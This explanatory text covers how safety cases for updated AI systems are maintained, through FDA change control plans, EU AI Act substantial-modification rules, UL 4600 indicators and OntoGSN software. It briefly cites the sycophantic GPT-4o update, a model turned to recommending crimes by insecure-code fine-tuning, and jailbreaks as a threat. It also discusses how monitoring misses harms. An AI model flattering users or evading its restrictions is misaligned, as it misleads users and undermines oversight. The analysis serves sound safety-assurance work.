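If the developer of the X-ray model releases a new version every month, the hospital has to repair its safety case each time, and the next version may be out before reviewers have approved the repair. Engineers and regulators have tried three ways to handle this. A regulator can approve a set of changes before anyone makes them. An operator can check during use whether the argument's assumptions still hold. Or software can track the argument and mark the parts that need attention.

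### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a medical device sold in the United States normally has to go back to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the maker skip this step for changes listed in a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for an AI device should contain, and the 2025 reissue keeps them.

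In the first part, the maker lists what may change. It could retrain the model on more data from the same kind of patients, accept images from other brands of scanner, or add an input such as the patient's age. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. Each change has to keep the device within its intended use, so the X-ray developer could list new scanners but not a new task, such as measuring the heart.

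The second part explains how the maker will test each change. It covers how the maker will collect new data, keep test data separate from training data, retrain the model, and tell users about the update. It also sets the pass marks for a new version. The maker has to compare each new version with the original as well as with the latest one, because small declines could otherwise add up. If each monthly version only had to be less than one percentage point worse than the last, performance could fall by nearly twelve points in a year without a failed test.

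The maker does not release a version that fails, and it records the failure. It may repeat a test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable, but an auditor should count the repeats, because a maker that keeps looking for such causes will eventually get a pass.

In the third part, the impact assessment, the maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update shows why the combined effect matters, since each of its changes had looked beneficial alone.

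A maker will probably need a new authorisation before releasing a significant change outside the plan, and the FDA can seize devices that depart from their plans. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

### How one device used its plan

Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that they have to distinguish from more than 200 other diseases. The FDA's 2024 authorisation included a change plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the maker, IMVARIA, describe an update under this plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 when these are missing.

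The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the study that supported the original authorisation. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients who had the disease and raised 26 false alarms, while version 1 identified 34 and raised 29. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Version 2 could pass without improving on version 1. It had to recognise more than 30% of the patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 80% of the others, as version 1 had to. It also had to be less than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure. That margin is generous for a device that finds 41% of cases, because losing ten points would mean missing about a quarter of the patients version 1 finds. Version 2 did much better than required. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the share of cases found ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better.

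Using the same patients makes the comparison fair, since any difference must come from the software. But the patients' records date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show how version 2 performs with scanners or treatments introduced later. Testing every update on the same 300 people is also a problem, because the maker will gradually learn which changes do well on them, even if it never trains a model on their records. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study isn't a new independent validation.

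Few makers have followed this route. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity but haven't identified why so few devices have a plan, according to Eglovitch (*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, 2026). They found a reported test protocol for only 83% of the plans, so an outside auditor would sometimes know that the FDA had approved future changes but not how the maker has to test them.

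### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to undergo a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. A *substantial modification* to the system triggers a new assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, applies this term to any change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, and to any change in the system's intended purpose.

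The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the first assessment covered them. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, also requires the provider to describe these changes in the technical documentation. The hospital's X-ray model doesn't learn by itself; its developer retrains it and ships a new version. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification includes only changes that the first assessment did not foresee or plan, so planned retraining probably wouldn't count either.

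*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe a future change. It treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to borrow from. A provider could write "periodic retraining on recent data", which would cover almost anything. If it instead named the data sources and pass marks, it would need a new assessment whenever a source changed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, notes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment.

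CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using a setting the vendor provided, because the code and training data stay the same but different people get interviews.

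A change can also do harm outside the system that its provider assessed. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate how risky an operation is for each patient. A second system, from a different vendor, monitors patients on the ward afterwards, with looser alarm thresholds for those rated low-risk. The first vendor recalibrates its system under an approved plan, and its estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the share of patients rated high-risk falls from 20% to 12% (invented figures). Eight patients in every hundred then move to the looser thresholds, which the second vendor never tested on such patients. Both vendors have followed the rules, and nobody has made a substantial modification.

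None of this applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the main requirements for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Most high-risk systems placed on the market before their date are exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives providers a reason to delay large improvements, including ones that would make a system safer.

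### A claim about a set of versions

In an assurance case, a change plan replaces the claim that version 1.0 is acceptably safe with a claim about many versions, most of which don't exist yet:

*Every version that results from a listed change and passes the listed tests is acceptably safe for the stated use.*

An author could draw this as a GSN pattern with blanks for the version number and the test report, then fill in the blanks for each release and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. The reviewer then focuses on the tests instead of the model, because the claim is only as good as the tests' ability to stop a bad version.

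A claim about every version is harder to support than a claim about one. The hospital's test on 3,000 urgent images lets through about 5% of versions whose error rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000. Suppose one in ten of the developer's candidate versions is that bad. Each month, the chance that the candidate is bad and still passes is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. Over two years of monthly candidates, the chance that at least one bad version gets into use is

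1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁴ ≈ 11%

To bring this down to 1%, the hospital would need to test each version on about 5,500 urgent images without a mistake, instead of 3,000. The FDA will also consider plans that give each hospital a version adapted to its own patients. Fifty hospitals would produce 1,200 candidates in the same two years, and at least one bad version would almost certainly pass the old test.

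The contents of the set are at least clear for the X-ray model, but the boundary is much harder to draw for a general-purpose language model. CERRE observes that such systems generally lack a first assessment that defines an intended purpose, so there is no baseline to compare a change with.

One option is to limit how much training goes into a change. EU guidelines already use a similar limit to decide who is responsible for a modified model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that the threshold for treating the result as a new model is a third of the original's training computation. Computation is fairly easy to measure but a poor guide to behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it recommend crimes, and this takes only a tiny fraction of the original computation.

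A developer could instead define the set by test results and include any version that scores below fixed limits on tests for dangerous abilities and bad conduct. This is closer to what people care about, but it covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o would have been included, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

The most secure boundary limits the actions the model can take. Ordinary software enforces the £100 limit on the bank's assistant, so the limit holds for every future version of the model, even untested ones. But it doesn't prevent bad advice. To address that, the bank has to write a plan for its own assistant, with its own customers and test conversations, rather than for the underlying model, and it has to know when the model changes. Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update a model without the system owner's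 control, so the bank's contract should let it keep the old version until the new one has passed.

### Monitoring the argument's assumptions

UL 4600 is a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020 by Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation. It requires a safety case and calls for developers to connect *safety performance indicators* to the claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the attached claim is false or at least in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. A taxi company's measurements of passenger waiting time are not safety performance indicators, because no safety claim depends on them.

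Suppose the maker of a driverless car claims that its cars stay out of active construction closures. It could count how many closures the cars enter per thousand they encounter. Unlike a count of injury crashes, this measurement would have included the construction incidents behind California's freeway ban on Waymo. Under UL 4600, developers choose their own indicators and thresholds, and a reviewer then has to judge those choices.

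Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center, with Ibrahim Habli of York, proposed in 2015 to connect such measurements to the argument. In their *dynamic safety case*, engineers identify the main sources of doubt in the argument, monitor data related to them, analyse how the data affect confidence, and respond. The engineers write rules for the response in advance, each with a condition and an action. In their short paper, Denney, Pai and Habli present this as a framework to develop and do not claim to have tried it in service.

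The X-ray hospital could write a rule of this kind for its assumption about scanners, since X-ray files normally record which machine produced them:

- *Condition:* an image arrives from a scanner that the safety case doesn't list.
- *Action:* send the image to a radiologist without a rank, mark the assumption as in doubt, and give a named engineer the job of testing the model on the new scanner.

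This rule works on the first image, before the model has made any mistake. It also works if the radiology department does not think of a new scanner as a change to the model.

A threshold for actual mistakes is harder to choose. A model that just meets the hospital's limit makes 1.5 mistakes a month on average. The table shows how two thresholds would perform if the mistakes were independent and staff noticed all of them.

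| Alarm goes off at | Chance of an alarm each month if the model is exactly at the limit | Chance if its error rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mistakes in a month | 19% | 83% |
| 5 mistakes in a month | 2% | 47% |

With the lower threshold, a model exactly at the limit would set off the alarm about every five months. Staff would have to investigate each time, and they might come to treat the alarm as the train drivers treated their buzzer. With the higher threshold, false alarms would be rare, but a tripled error rate would last about two months on average before anyone acted. By then, about ten urgent images would have gone to the bottom of the queue. The developer might also have replaced the faulty version, in which case the alarm would be about a model the hospital no longer runs.

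Regulators of driverless cars want this kind of monitoring too. A United Nations regulation in force since 2021 covers automated driving only on motorways and similar roads. UN regulators prepared a much broader one for adoption in June 2026. It requires a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, write a safety case, and monitor its vehicles once they are on the road. The manufacturer must report serious events quickly and the rest in regular reports. These reports could reveal patterns that no single company sees, but much depends on which events count as reportable.

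### Harms that are rare, late or unseen

Monitoring works best for problems that are frequent, quick to appear and easy to recognise, which the worst harms often aren't. Driverless cars, for instance, cause too few deaths for engineers to judge a single version of the software by them, so engineers watch for events that tend to come before accidents, such as passing too close to a pedestrian. The safety case then needs a sideclaim that fewer close passes mean fewer deaths, which may not hold for deaths with other causes.

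Some harms become apparent long after the mistake. Britain invites women for breast screening every three years, so a cancer that an AI system misses may go unnoticed until the next visit. If the developer updated the system every month, it would have changed 36 times by then. A record of the missed cancer would still help in judging the developer, but it would come too late to withdraw the version responsible.

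Other harms are never recorded. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after release, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture gradual degradation, because a slow decline isn't a reportable event. Doctors report injuries caused by a device, but no one reports that it finds slightly fewer tumours than it did last year.

Problems are even harder to detect when the people who could report them like the system's behaviour. A user may rate a conversation highly even though the chatbot encouraged them to stop taking medication. An indicator that counted complaints or thumbs-down ratings could therefore have improved while GPT-4o was becoming sycophantic. The bank could instead pay people to read a random sample of its assistant's conversations every week. If they read 300 and found no harmful advice, the bank could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that week's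 conversations contained any, provided that the readers could recognise it. If the assistant had a million conversations a week, almost 10,000 of them could still contain harmful advice.

### Letting software maintain the argument

An operator who notices a change still has to find the affected claims, which can take days in a case with hundreds of boxes. In *OntoGSN*, Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025) use software to do this. They went through the 2021 GSN standard three times, sentence by sentence, and turned it into an *ontology*, a vocabulary with definitions and rules that a computer can apply. It contains 468 formal statements and 58 rules. Each box in a diagram becomes a record with properties, such as whether it is valid or in doubt, and each arrow becomes a link between records. The software can also import diagrams from Adelard's widely used editor.

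If an engineer marks an assumption as invalid, the software also marks every claim attached to it as invalid. If the engineer later marks the assumption as valid, the software doesn't automatically restore the claims. This is a sensible precaution, because a claim may have other problems.

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues use the example of an argument that a language model is robust to hostile inputs. One threat is a *jailbreak*, a prompt written to make the model ignore its restrictions. An engineer can ask the software which claims the defeater "Jailbreak" affects, which claims still lack evidence, or which evidence is more than 180 days old. Another query finds every claim whose context refers to a particular GPT model, which the bank would need if its supplier replaced that model. When someone adds a file containing a new hostile input, the software can also attach a defeater to the claim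 that the model resists attacks.

The software checks the argument's records and links but not what the statements mean, which the researchers list as a limitation. The jailbreak query looks for defeaters that contain the word "jailbreak", so it would miss one that an engineer described as "a prompt that gets round the refusals". The software would also accept a test report that contradicts the claim above it, as long as the report had the right kind of link.

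Some of the automation could make a weak case look strong. One query adds a new file to certain claims every 30 days, which would make the evidence look recent even if nobody had read the file. Another marks everything connected to a valid benchmark dataset as valid. But a dataset can be accurate and still be wrong for the claim, as SCSC warns about evidence in general. An auditor should ask who or what set each "valid" mark, and when.

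The rules can also be too strict. In the simplified version the researchers published, one rule treats a claim as false whenever an assumption attached to it is false. If the hospital's test images don't resemble those in use, the claim about ranking loses its support, but the model may still rank well. Kelly and McDermid's procedure for tracing changes would only mark the claim as doubtful and leave an engineer to decide whether it still holds.

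People still have to write the claims, notice changes, choose which box each change affects, and judge whether new evidence is good enough. The software then finds the consequences faster and more reliably than a person reading the diagram. Whether this leads to better-maintained cases is unknown. The researchers checked that their rules are consistent and asked the group that maintains GSN for comments, but they haven't compared teams that use the software with teams that don't.

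### When nobody foresaw the change

Suppose surgeons at the hospital start using a new type of chest drain. On an X-ray, the edge of its tube looks like the edge of a healthy lung, so version 1.0 begins to rank some collapsed lungs low. The model and the scanners haven't changed, but the people who wrote the safety case didn't consider drains.

A change plan applies only when the developer modifies the model, so it doesn't help until somebody has found the cause. If the plan allows retraining on new images of the same kind, the developer can then add X-rays that show the drain, run the agreed tests and release a corrected version without waiting for the regulator. The test set also needs images of the drain, or the tests can't show whether the correction worked. If the best solution is one the plan doesn't list, such as a separate program that detects drains, the developer probably has to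 apply for a new authorisation. Stopping for review is a safe response to an unexpected change in the model, but patients may wait longer for a repair.

Monitoring can detect the problem without anyone understanding it, because the count of mistakes rises whatever the cause. But if the drain adds only one mistake a month, the average rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and an alarm set at five mistakes would go off in only about 11% of months. The rule about unlisted scanners wouldn't help. The hospital could also have staff report every incident that matches no hazard in its log. One report would be enough to start an investigation, whereas several mistakes have to occur before a count can be distinguished from chance.

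OntoGSN has no information about the drain until someone enters it. Its search for old evidence might flag the test report because of its age, but repeating the test on images from before the new drain would give the same reassuring result. Once an engineer records the drain as a defeater, the software can list the affected claims within seconds, including some in parts of the case the engineer has never read.

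The fastest protection in this example is a radiologist who notices the odd line on an image during the first week and knows whom to tell. The hospital can make this a separate claim in the argument, supported by evidence that staff report such things and that someone follows up.
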